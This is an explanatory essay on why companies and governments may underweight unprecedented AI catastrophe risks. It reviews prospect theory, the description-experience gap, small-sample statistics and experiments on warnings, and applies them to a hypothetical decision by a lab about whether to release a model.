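# Why decision makers underweight unprecedented AI risks and which corrections work

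## What it means to underweight a risk that has never happened

People often underweight rare disasters, meaning that they make decisions as if a disaster were less likely than the best available estimate. Most of what psychologists and economists know about underweighting comes from harms that have happened before, such as floods, bank failures and losses in laboratory gambles. An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind that has never occurred, so nobody can count how often it happens. A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is one such risk, and companies and governments already have to make decisions about it. Whether they underweight it is in dispute, and the dispute is hard to settle partly because people use "underweighting" for several different mistakes.

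Suppose a lab has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it. The release would bring in $2 billion, a figure the finance department can defend. The lab's safety staff think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will help someone make a weapon that kills a million people. These figures are hypothetical, but labs do face this decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company, which makes the Claude models, to publish reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks, including "existential threats".

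The usual way to compare the gain with the harm is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of them is an expected loss of $10 billion, five times the gain. The release is worth it only if the true chance is below 1 in 5,000, at least for someone who counts strangers' lives in full and cares only about the average outcome. If the chance is higher, the lab should hold the model back or pay for safeguards.

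### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the lab releases the model with no new safeguards. An outsider sees only the release, but the leaders could have reached that decision in several ways.

The decision makers may have put the chance at 1 in 100,000. That made the expected loss $100 million, and the release looked well worth it. If they made a mistake, it was in estimating the probability.

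They may instead have accepted the 1 in 1,000 figure but given it almost no influence on their choice. The influence an outcome has on a choice is its decision weight. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) explains that researchers infer decision weights from people's choices. An outcome's decision weight need not match the probability a person would state if asked.

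Or the leaders believed the figure, weighed it properly, concluded that they ought to wait, and released anyway.

A better forecast can correct an estimate that is too low, but it won't help if leaders already believe the forecast and still give the risk too little weight.

A person can overestimate the probability of a rare event and still give it too little weight when choosing. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009), 24 students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. Pressing one always lost them 3 points. Pressing the other lost them 20 points 15% of the time and nothing otherwise, so the two were equally bad on average. In the second half of the session, the students also estimated after each choice how likely the 20-point loss was on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, although the rate they had seen was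 about 16%. At 27%, the risky button would lose them an average of 5.4 points a round, nearly twice as much as the safe one, yet they pressed it 80% of the time.

*Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in three experiments and traced it to most participants' mistaken belief that they could predict the sequence of losses. Someone who expects to see a loss coming will press the risky button on most rounds and switch on the few that look dangerous, which is consistent with that belief. So what looks like underweighting may be a wrong belief about something other than the average odds. Lab leaders who accept the 1 in 1,000 risk but expect clear warning signs first may be reasoning the same way, and if so, it would make sense to examine their confidence in the warning.

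A low weight may not be an error. Barberis (2013), in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, treats estimates as beliefs and weights as preferences, and argues that overestimating a rare event is a mistake while overweighting it is less clearly one. By the same logic, a person who gives little weight to a small danger to themselves may just have unusual preferences. That defence is weak for the lab, because most of the million people in the example had no say in the release.

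Failures to act are easier to find in public records. A US law of 2005 gave NASA until 2020 to locate nine in ten of the asteroids and other near-Earth objects that measure 140 metres or more. At first, as Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, recounts, the project went largely without funding. Legislators had recognised the risk and set a target, and then didn't pay for it. (One could reply that voting for a search costs nothing, and that the missing budget shows how little weight they gave the risk all along. The line between a low weight and a failure to act isn't always sharp.)

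AI companies can end up in this position for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends safety measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone, because a developer that pauses while its rivals continue could leave the world less safe. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the previous version of the policy, points out that the company now has a way to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Whether proceeding would then be a failure depends on whether Anthropic is right about the effect of pausing alone.

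### The weight of a stated 1%

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as an account of how people actually choose between gambles. In it, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted the following curve to the choices of 25 graduate students:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

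Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and γ is a number estimated from each person's choices. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. The students' choices implied a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At these values, w(p) is higher than p for small probabilities and lower than p for moderate and large ones.

A stated 1% chance of a loss counts for about 4% in the choice, because 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.0417 / 1.051 = 0.0397. The corresponding calculation for a 1% chance of a gain gives about 5.5%.

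Tversky and Kahneman consider the curve reliable only between 5% and 95%, so the 4% is an extrapolation. But they also asked the students directly about 1% chances. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400, an expected loss of $4, as equivalent to a sure loss of $14. For a 1% chance of losing $200, an expected loss of $2, the median answer was $3. The first answer is 3.5 times the expected loss and the second is 1.5 times, so the exact multiple is only a rough guide. People seem to overweight even smaller chances too. Barberis reports that they typically prefer paying $5 to facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000, which is also an expected loss of $5.

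This complicates the claim that labs and governments underweight the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has lived through one, so decision makers know the risk only from descriptions such as forecasts, scenarios and percentages. Prospect theory predicts that people give rare events too much weight when the odds are described to them. Hertwig and colleagues found that people gave rare events too little weight when they learned the odds from outcomes they had observed. The claim therefore needs an explanation of why a risk that people know only from description would get too little attention.

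Perhaps people treat a run of uneventful releases as experience, which then outweighs the description of the risk. Barberis mentions in a footnote that people may ignore an event altogether once they judge it improbable enough, which the 1992 curve does not allow for. The premise may also be false, and AI catastrophe may already get as much weight as it deserves, or more.

### Rare is different from unprecedented

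The students in these gambles either read the odds or could learn them by watching, but neither is possible with an unprecedented risk. *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 2010) sorts risks by whether the harm has happened and whether anyone has it in mind. A harm that has never happened is a "virgin" risk if nobody has thought of it and becomes a "contemplated" risk once people recognise it. AI catastrophe is a contemplated risk. Harms that have happened are "experienced" if people still think about them and "neglected" if they have stopped.

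A severe flood in St. Louis is rare but not unprecedented. Records there go back to the early 1800s, but Kousky and colleagues estimate that it would take thousands of years of data to pin down the chance of a once-a-century flood, even if the rivers never changed. Still, the existing records show that such a flood can happen and that it doesn't happen every five years.

A record with no events is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from a short record by adding one to the number of times it has happened and dividing by the number of trials plus two. Suppose labs have released 50 powerful models without a catastrophe. If all 50 count as trials, the chance for the next release is 1 in 52, or about 2%. If those models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, none of them counts as a trial, and the rule gives 1 in 2, which is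 just its starting assumption. Kousky and colleagues describe the same difficulty with terrorism, where outsiders can't count the trials because they don't know how many attacks the authorities have prevented.

The economist Frank Knight is usually credited with distinguishing risk from uncertainty. Rakow (2010) summarises the distinction in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, where "risk" means that people know the chance and "uncertainty" means that they cannot measure it. Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that rare catastrophes are a problem because societies cannot learn from experience how to manage them, as they can with more ordinary shared problems.

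The lack of a precedent could lead people to underreact or overreact to a risk. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) predicts that people will most often neglect the size of a harm when they have neither experienced it nor thought much about it, because the probability seems close to zero and they never ask how bad the outcome would be. But the paper also describes an experiment in which law students said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. When the description of the death was gruesome, both groups offered about the same amount, which means they were ignoring the probability and considering only the harm. Accounts of AI catastrophe are often vivid, so people may also overreact to AI risks.

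### Calling a risk underweighted when nobody knows its probability

When the true chance of an event is unknown, it may be unclear what giving it "too little weight" means. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are guesses, because no comparable past cases or reliable theory support them. In a large forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts and low ones from forecasting specialists differed by a factor of at least 100. Track records can't settle whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell that person from a perfect forecaster.

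This is a strong argument against claiming that the chance is 3% and that governments must act on that figure. It is a weaker argument against the claim that decision makers underweight the risk, because comparisons that don't require the true number can support that claim.

The most direct way to identify underweighting is to compare a decision with the decision maker's own estimate of the risk. If a lab's leaders put the risk at 1 in 1,000 but choose as if it were 1 in 100,000, they underweight it by a factor of 100, whatever the true probability is. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts may be useful to companies and object only to their use in public policy. This comparison can miss underweighting, though, because a lab can keep its stated estimate low enough to match its choices.

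The range of expert estimates helps with that, up to a point. The estimates are spread too widely to show that 1 in 1,000 is wrong, but they can show that a choice makes sense under none of them. In the example, the charge of underweighting fails if a good number of informed people put the chance below the break-even figure of 1 in 5,000. The experts may also share a bias, since people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into the field.

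A third benchmark is what people pay to reduce other risks of death. Jones multiplies a 1% risk by the $10 million value of a life and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, roughly $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US gave up about 4% of its output when the mortality risk was around 0.3%. By these standards, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even if we place no value on future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

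But whether AI spending looks too low depends on which risks it is compared with. Chevalier, replying to Jones, chose asteroids because they too could kill everyone and because one country's spending on protection also benefits others. Chevalier roughly estimates that $3 billion of US spending cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that is an expected 4,100 or so lives saved, at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. So a level of AI spending that looks negligent compared with the Covid response might look normal compared with asteroid defence. But asteroid defence may itself be underfunded, in which case it is evidence of the problem and can't show how much spending on AI risk is enough.

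The remaining test is consistency across choices. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had maintained planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk. The yearly chance of an asteroid that could bring down civilisation is about 1 in 700,000, far below the 1% over roughly a decade that Jones assumes for AI. The budgets could still be consistent, because a dollar may buy more safety against asteroids. NASA showed in a 2022 test mission that it can knock an asteroid off course, and nobody has an equally clear demonstration for AI. A convincing case of inconsistency would need two risks with similar odds, similar stakes and a similar chance that the money works.

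## Why a run of safe outcomes lowers the weight of rare events

People tend to give rare losses too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them by watching outcomes. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Each AI release that passes without a catastrophe adds to a record of safe outcomes, and developers may end up giving that record more weight than forecasts of catastrophe.

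A run of safe outcomes can also lead people to drop ordinary precautions. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, describe Israeli drivers who paid for car radios with a detachable panel to protect them from theft. Within a year many had stopped detaching the panel, since nothing much had happened. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap may also help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccination. Both can look up that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but the doctor has also given the vaccine many times and probably never seen a seizure. The doctor's calm may well be the better guide here, since a safe record can also correct an exaggerated fear.

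### Drawing samples and choosing with feedback

Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between options that could win or lose them a few points, each worth two cents. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option. Pressing a button drew one outcome at random from that option, with no money at stake. Students could press either button as often as they liked before picking an option to play once for money. Psychologists call this the sampling design. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 students in each group answered each problem.

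The table shows how many chose the option containing the rare outcome. Amounts are in points, and an option yields zero points when its stated outcome does not occur.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after drawing samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 0 (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of −32 | −3 for sure | −32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
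| 80% chance of −4 | −3 for sure | 0 (good) | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

Students who drew samples were more willing than the readers to accept a rare bad outcome and less willing to bet on a rare good one. Both differences make sense if the rare outcome had less influence on them. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the problem with a 20% chance of 4 fell short of statistical significance. The row closest to a disaster is the one with a 10% chance of losing 32. That gamble is slightly worse on average than the sure loss of 3, and twice as many people took it after sampling as after reading the odds. (The researchers counted anything up to a 20% chance as rare, which is a long way from the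 probabilities people discuss for catastrophes.)

*Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (Barron and Erev, 2003) reports experiments in which people could learn only from the results of their own earlier choices. Each person chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times and saw after each choice what the chosen button had paid, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), which reanalysed the data. As in most real decisions, there were no free trials, and every choice counted towards earnings. When the options were 3 points for sure and an 80% chance of 4, people chose the gamble 63% of the time. Only 20% had chosen it when Kahneman and Tversky described the same odds in 1979.

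Someone who abandons a button after one bad loss never finds out whether the loss was typical, so some experiments show what both buttons would have given. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) used this design over 100 rounds. One button always gave 0 points. The other gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 otherwise, so it lost points on average, yet people chose it in 71% of rounds. A company that keeps releasing products that might do great harm faces a roughly similar pattern of frequent small gains and rare large losses. But the loss in this experiment came up about ten times in 100 rounds, and nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe.

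The gap is usually smaller than the first experiments suggested. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled studies that used the sampling design, covering more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points when the researchers scored choices as Hertwig and colleagues had, and 13.4 points when they compared them with prospect theory's predictions.

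The size of the gap depended mostly on whether one of the options was a sure thing. When one was, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap fell to about 7.5 points and nearly vanished on one of the two measures. One reason may be that both options then contain rare outcomes, so neglecting one offsets neglecting the other. Paying people for good choices did not change the gap.

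It isn't clear which of these cases applies to an AI lab. A leader who sees holding a model back as the safe choice is comparing a safe option with a risky one, and the experiments found a large gap in that case. A leader who fears that a less careful rival will release first is comparing two risks. The experiments suggest a smaller gap there, though gambles for points may be a poor guide to such a decision.

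### The arithmetic of small samples

The students in the sampling experiment stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32.

If an event has probability p on each independent draw, the chance of never seeing it in n draws is (1 − p)^n. For a 10% event and seven draws, that is 0.9^7, or 48%. The same formula applies to years. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of having none in 30 years is 0.99^30, or 74%, so about three in four towns facing that risk would see no disaster in that time.

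In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev calculates how long a record can be and still probably contain no rare event. If the event has probability p on each draw, the chance of seeing none stays above one half as long as the number of draws is below log(0.5)/log(1 − p). For a 5% event, that means up to 13 draws. For a 1% event, the same calculation gives 68, so a person who faces a 1% risk each year has a better than even chance of not seeing it happen in 68 years.

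Even a sample that includes a rare event can understate how often it happens. Suppose people each draw 15 times from an option with a 10% event. About 21% of them see it zero times and 34% see it once, so 55% see it less often than its true rate. The other 45% see it at least twice, which is at least 13% of their draws. The rate averaged across everyone is still 10%. A group that votes could therefore neglect a risk that its members have collectively observed at the correct frequency. With a global AI catastrophe, everyone shares one record, so no minority has lived through the event and can warn the rest.

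The real samples were more lopsided than this example. Among Hertwig and colleagues' students, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied, and their choices followed what they had seen. When one gamble carried a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its true rate chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at or above that rate. Wulff and colleagues found that in 36% of the cases where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome never turned up.

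People could behave like this by averaging what each button has paid and picking the one with the higher average, without distorting any probabilities. Wulff and colleagues found that this rule matched the typical person's choices 89% of the time when the sample had missed an outcome and 66% when it had not.

### The dispute over what else is going on

If the gap arises only because rare events are missing from people's samples, better data should close it, but better data won't be enough if people also discount rare events that appeared in their samples at the true rate. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, point out that in the usual experiments, people who read the odds and people who sample outcomes differ both in how they learn and in what they end up knowing.

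*An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the possible causes of the gap, using 198 participants and virtual decks of cards. Each deck had cards of two colours, and participants knew how much money each colour was worth. One group read the percentage of each colour. Another went through all 40 cards one by one, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the colours on the screen when choosing. To test the effect of memory, the researchers removed the record for some participants. To test the effect of disliking unknown odds, they gave others the record without telling them that it covered every card. A final group also had a record but saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true proportions exactly.

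Readers and samplers differed by about 9 percentage points overall, close to the average in the meta-analysis. The only cause with a statistically significant effect by itself was a sample of 18 cards that contained too few of the rare colour. Cubitt and colleagues then estimated decision weights from a series of choices between each deck and a sure payment. People who had seen the whole deck generally gave rare outcomes more weight than their probability, as readers do. When the sample under-represented the rare colour, the weights for rare outcomes were mostly indistinguishable from the true probabilities, because the shortage of rare cards offset people's continuing tendency to overweight rare outcomes.

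This is the best evidence against the idea that experience itself makes people discount rare events, but the decks offered only prizes, never losses. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect, and the estimates did show some lower weights for rare prizes among people who had no record to consult. Earlier estimates of decision weights from experience also conflict. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses that found underweighting and 14 that found overweighting.

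A gap also appears in experiments where everyone's sample is representative. Barron and Ursino first found, for each student, two gambles the student liked about equally, so that differences in taste for risk would not affect the result. They then had students draw every ball from two boxes of 100, which the computer refilled with the same balls for the real draw. These students chose the gamble with the larger, less likely prize 38% of the time, compared with 56% for students who had read the odds. Most of those who drew the balls had kept a tally, so forgetting does not easily explain the difference. The gap also remained in 3,681 choices that Wulff and colleagues picked out because people had happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates.

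In the sampling design, missing events probably account for most of the gap, and something else accounts for the rest. Repeated choice is harder to explain this way. In Barron and Ursino's version of the two-button task with a 20-point loss, described earlier, all 24 students watched the same sequence, which contained the loss at exactly its true rate. They still pressed the risky button most of the time.

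One explanation is that people give more weight to recent outcomes, and rare events are seldom recent. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people decided when to stop drawing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Perhaps people stop once they see something that convinces them, in which case the last draws would agree with the choice even if people weighted all the draws equally.

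Another possibility is that people consult only a handful of memories, however many they have. Hertwig and Erev report on a contest in which research teams tried to predict people's choices. The leading models of choice from experience assumed that a person recalls about five past outcomes of each option and chooses the option that did better. If an event occurs in 10% of rounds, five recalled outcomes will include no example of it 59% of the time, even if the person has watched hundreds of rounds.

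### Why caution can dip soon after a loss

*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev, 2015) describes how a rare outcome's effect on later choices falls and then rises. As Erev summarises the experiments, the effect was weakest three rounds after the outcome and strongest 11 to 16 rounds after. Horowitz and Plonsky saw the same dip, with people most likely to press the risky button three rounds after a 10-point loss. If people simply remembered recent events best, they would instead be most careful right after a loss.

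Erev's explanation is that people compare the last few outcomes with earlier stretches that looked the same, and do what would have worked best then. Suppose a person in round 64 is choosing between a safe option and a gamble that gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 otherwise, and matches on the last three outcomes. After three gains in a row, about 44 earlier rounds look similar. A recent loss makes the situation look unusual, so the person has fewer than five similar rounds to draw on. A sample of five often contains no loss, so the gamble has about a 59% chance of looking better than the safe option, compared with just under 50% for a sample of 44.

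Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, found that rare losses produce the wave only when people see the results of both options. The rounds also last only a few seconds each, so the wave is not a reliable guide to how quickly concern fades after a real disaster. The wave is still evidence against the simple view that people neglect rare events because they forget them.

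Horowitz and Plonsky gave the same task to two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models chose the risky button in 74% to 90% of rounds, more often than people did, but their choices didn't show the wave. After a loss, they avoided the button for one round and then went back to it. Both models are long out of date, but the result shows that quite different ways of learning can lead to similar neglect of a rare loss.

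### When the event has never happened

In all of these experiments, the rare outcome could occur. Students in the original sampling design who never saw it could not know about it, whereas anyone deciding about AI has heard of the catastrophe. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* attributes part of the description-experience gap to a "mere-presentation" effect, in which naming a rare outcome is enough to raise its weight. The students almost entirely neglected outcomes they had never seen, so their results probably overstate how much a safe record lowers the weight of a risk people already have in mind. Cubitt and colleagues' participants are a closer match because they knew both prizes in advance, and a small sample still lowered the weight they gave to the rarer one.

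*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people underweighted rare outcomes less when the outcomes were also extreme. This effect might not extend to a catastrophe that has never occurred, because the participants had seen the extreme outcomes and could remember them.

A safe record should reduce concern, but often only very slightly. Suppose a town's yearly risk of disaster is either 1% or 0.1%, and the two seem equally likely. The chance of thirty safe years in a row is 74% at the higher risk and 97% at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, thirty safe years should therefore raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 57%. A resident who concludes that the risk must be 0.1% is far more certain than the evidence justifies.

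Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a disaster without needing a list of candidate risks. After 30 safe years, it puts the chance of a disaster in the next year at 1 in 32, or about 3%. The rule assumes that every probability from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the record began. Statisticians sometimes start instead from the Jeffreys prior, which favours probabilities near 0 and 100%. With the same evidence, it gives 0.5/31, or 1.6%, about half of Laplace's estimate, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

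The usual upper limit on the yearly risk p is the value at which n years without an event would have only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty safe years are therefore compatible with a risk as high as 9.5% a year (the shortcut gives 10%), though the true risk may be far lower.

By these calculations, a safe record would tell little to the lab in the earlier example, which had to decide whether the chance of catastrophe from a release was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Suppose the lab had released 50 earlier models safely and each carried the same risk. The chance of 50 safe releases was 95% under the higher figure and 99.95% under the lower. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 51 to 49. The lab would need about 15,000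 safe releases to bring the rule-of-three limit below the break-even risk of 1 in 5,000.

Even that assumes that every release carries the same risk, but developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't. Suppose two labs have each released ten generations of models safely. At the first lab, every model carries a 1% risk, so the chance of ten safe generations was 0.99^10, or about 90%. At the second, the risk doubles with each generation; it reached 5% with the tenth model and will be 10% for the next. The chance of ten safe generations there was also about 90%, yet the second lab's next release is ten times as dangerous as the first's.

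More model generations with safe outcomes would not solve this problem. A clean record limits how large the total risk from all past models could plausibly have been. It is evidence about the next model only if one assumes something about how that model resembles the earlier ones. The record could even overstate the next model's risk, because safeguards may improve faster than models become dangerous. Either way, the lab has to support the assumed resemblance with evidence about the models themselves, such as what they can do in tests and how well the safeguards hold.

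Relying on similar past cases can be sensible. Hertwig and Erev give the example of firefighters, who seem to predict how a fire will behave by recalling similar fires. Firefighters have seen how those fires ended, including the ones that went badly. AI developers have only cases that ended safely, and it is unclear which of them resemble the next model.

People may also be slow to notice that the odds have changed. Most experiments on learning from experience keep the odds fixed, and Erev points out that people in them still look for patterns, as if the odds might be shifting. In experiments where conditions do change, people tend to respond too little. A developer who makes the same mistake would treat 50 releases of 50 different models as 50 trials with the same odds.

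## What a warning does against a safe record

Anyone deciding about AI has to weigh forecasts and scenarios that describe a catastrophe against daily experience that contains none. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives an example from outside AI. South Koreans fought Covid-19 vigilantly a few years after an outbreak of a related virus, yet they dismiss the prospect of nuclear annihilation.

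Hertwig and Wulff sort people by whether they know a risk from descriptions, from experience, from both or from neither. People with only descriptions, like the parents in the vaccination example, will probably give rare harms too much weight, while people with only experience, like the doctors, will probably give them too little. When people have both, experience often influences them more, and a warning has less effect as safe experience builds up. When people have neither, nobody can describe the odds, and Hertwig and Wulff call research on the description-experience gap "mute" about this case.

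A lab that has released many models has both warnings and a safe record. But the warnings come without agreed odds, which puts the lab somewhat closer to having neither. In the main experiments on warnings, the researchers told people the true probability. A warning with disputed odds would presumably have less influence against a safe record, though those experiments can't confirm this.

### Warnings that arrive late

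Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether a warning has less effect on people who have already taken the risk without harm. Students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other usually paid 13 cents, but each press had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. Half of the students read a warning about the loss and its probability before they began. The others read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the start.

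In the first version, with 62 students, those who got the late warning chose the risky button 19% more often over the last 50 rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students with the early warning had also pressed the risky button less, so they had seen fewer of its 13-cent payments. The second version removed this difference in experience by showing all 67 students what both buttons paid in every round. The late group then chose the risky button 80% of the time and the early group 53%. In the third version, with 46 students, any loss came only at the end of the session, so nobody could see one while choosing. The late group chose the risky button 71% of the time and the early group 46%.

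The safe rounds gave the late group no good reason to discount the warning. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss per press, 50 presses pass without one 95% of the time, so an uneventful first half was likely even if the warning was accurate. Bayes' rule also gives the same answer whichever piece of information comes first.

The late group's choices weren't obviously foolish, because the risky button paid 11.5 cents a press on average, and the early warning may have frightened people away from a good bet. To check, Barron and colleagues gave 50 other volunteers a full description of both buttons. When the volunteers had to pick one button for all 100 plays, 28% picked the risky one, and when they could divide the plays, they gave it 24% of them. Barron and colleagues conclude that the early warning brought people closer to what they would want if fully informed. But people who read the odds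 tend to overweight a rare loss, as prospect theory predicts, so the volunteers' choices aren't a neutral standard either.

Habit explains some of the difference between the groups. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and the late group had spent 50 rounds mostly pressing the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that these earlier choices explained about four-fifths of the difference right after the late warning, but only 10% to 30% of it on average over the remaining rounds. The late warning itself seems to have influenced people less, and new habits then amplified the effect.

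The early warning helped only when people were already making decisions. In a fourth version, 60 students only watched the buttons' results for 50 rounds before choosing for money. The timing of the warning made no significant difference, and even the early group chose the risky button 77% of the time. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, but if the result holds, people need to hear a warning when they start making the decision it concerns. Warnings about AI that circulated long before labs had powerful models to release may therefore have had less influence than their early date suggests.

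Barron and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In 1995, US regulators put their strongest warning on cisapride, a drug for stomach and bowel problems. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. Repeat users may have had a good reason to continue, because someone who has taken a drug safely for a year has learned something about how their body responds to it.

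Researchers have found for decades that people are less likely to notice or obey warnings about products they know well. But Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, points out that how familiar a product feels is only loosely related to how much someone has used it. People might therefore become complacent about AI because they constantly hear about it, even if they have no safe record of their own with it.

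Some experiments find that people misread their experience, but *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard* reports that people drew roughly the lessons from past outcomes that Bayes' rule recommends. The exceptions were that they took more risks when they chose repeatedly, and that habit and direct experience affected their choices. People who experienced more disasters were also more likely to pay for protection. An unprecedented risk has caused no disasters that could prompt people to protect themselves in this way.

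### News of other people's disasters

Showing people disasters that happen to others might help if a described probability is too weak. Newell, Rakow, Yechiam and Sambur tested this in *Rare disaster information can increase risk-taking* (2016) with a computer game in which people chose where to live over 400 rounds.

In the game described in *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022), players earned about 10 points a round in a safe village and about 15 in either of two risky ones, where anyone whose house was hit by a disaster lost about 541 points. In one risky village, a disaster came once in 100 rounds and struck 90% of the houses. In the other, disasters came once in ten rounds and struck 9%. Each house in both villages therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage per round, and average earnings after losses were almost the same in all three villages. For half of the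 game, the loss rose to about 819 points, which made the risky villages 25% worse than the safe one. The odds and losses stayed on the screen throughout.

One group of players learned only whether a disaster had struck their own house, a second saw the damage throughout their village, and a third saw it in every village. In a UNSW article (2015), Newell reports that the players who saw the most chose the risky villages more often. In Technion's *Information as a Sedative*, Yechiam says this is because detailed information emphasises how rare the disasters are. A player who follows every village mostly sees rounds without a disaster in the villages that pay more.

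Newell also mentions two cases from outside the laboratory. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, house sales suggested that new buyers lowered their risk estimates as information about earthquakes spread. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, residents of unaffected areas became less worried about waves high enough to warrant evacuation. The second case may have a different cause, because a dangerous wave can seem small beside the record-breaking ones people have just seen on the news.

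The main result did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiment. The two original experiments each used 60 people to compare news from one village with news from all villages. Liang and colleagues, who include three of the four original researchers, describe a 242-person replication whose plan they had registered in advance. It found no increase in risk-taking among people who saw news from every village. So there is little reason to think that reporting rare disasters makes people reckless, although it may not make them more careful.

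Despite a permanent and accurate warning, the 841 players in seven experiments with this game chose a risky village in 48% of rounds even when the risky villages were 25% worse on average. Choosing at random among the three villages would have given 67%, so the players did avoid the risk to some extent.

### Some people ignore the risk and others overpay

Averages like these can hide two opposite responses. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people in laboratory auctions bid for insurance against a loss. When the loss was unlikely, many people bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss.

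One explanation is that people have a threshold of concern, a probability below which they treat a risk as zero. *After the virtual flood* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2022) describes a general tendency to treat the probability of experiencing a rare event as zero, which psychologists call the "It won't happen to me" effect. If thresholds differ, some people can bid nothing for insurance while others bid more than the expected loss, even when the stated odds are the same. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. People whose threshold is above 1% bid nothing to insure against it. The others overweight the risk, and if they weigh it as if it were about 4%, they bid around $40. With equal numbers in each group, the average bid is $20, which looks like mild overweighting even though nobody bid close to that amount.

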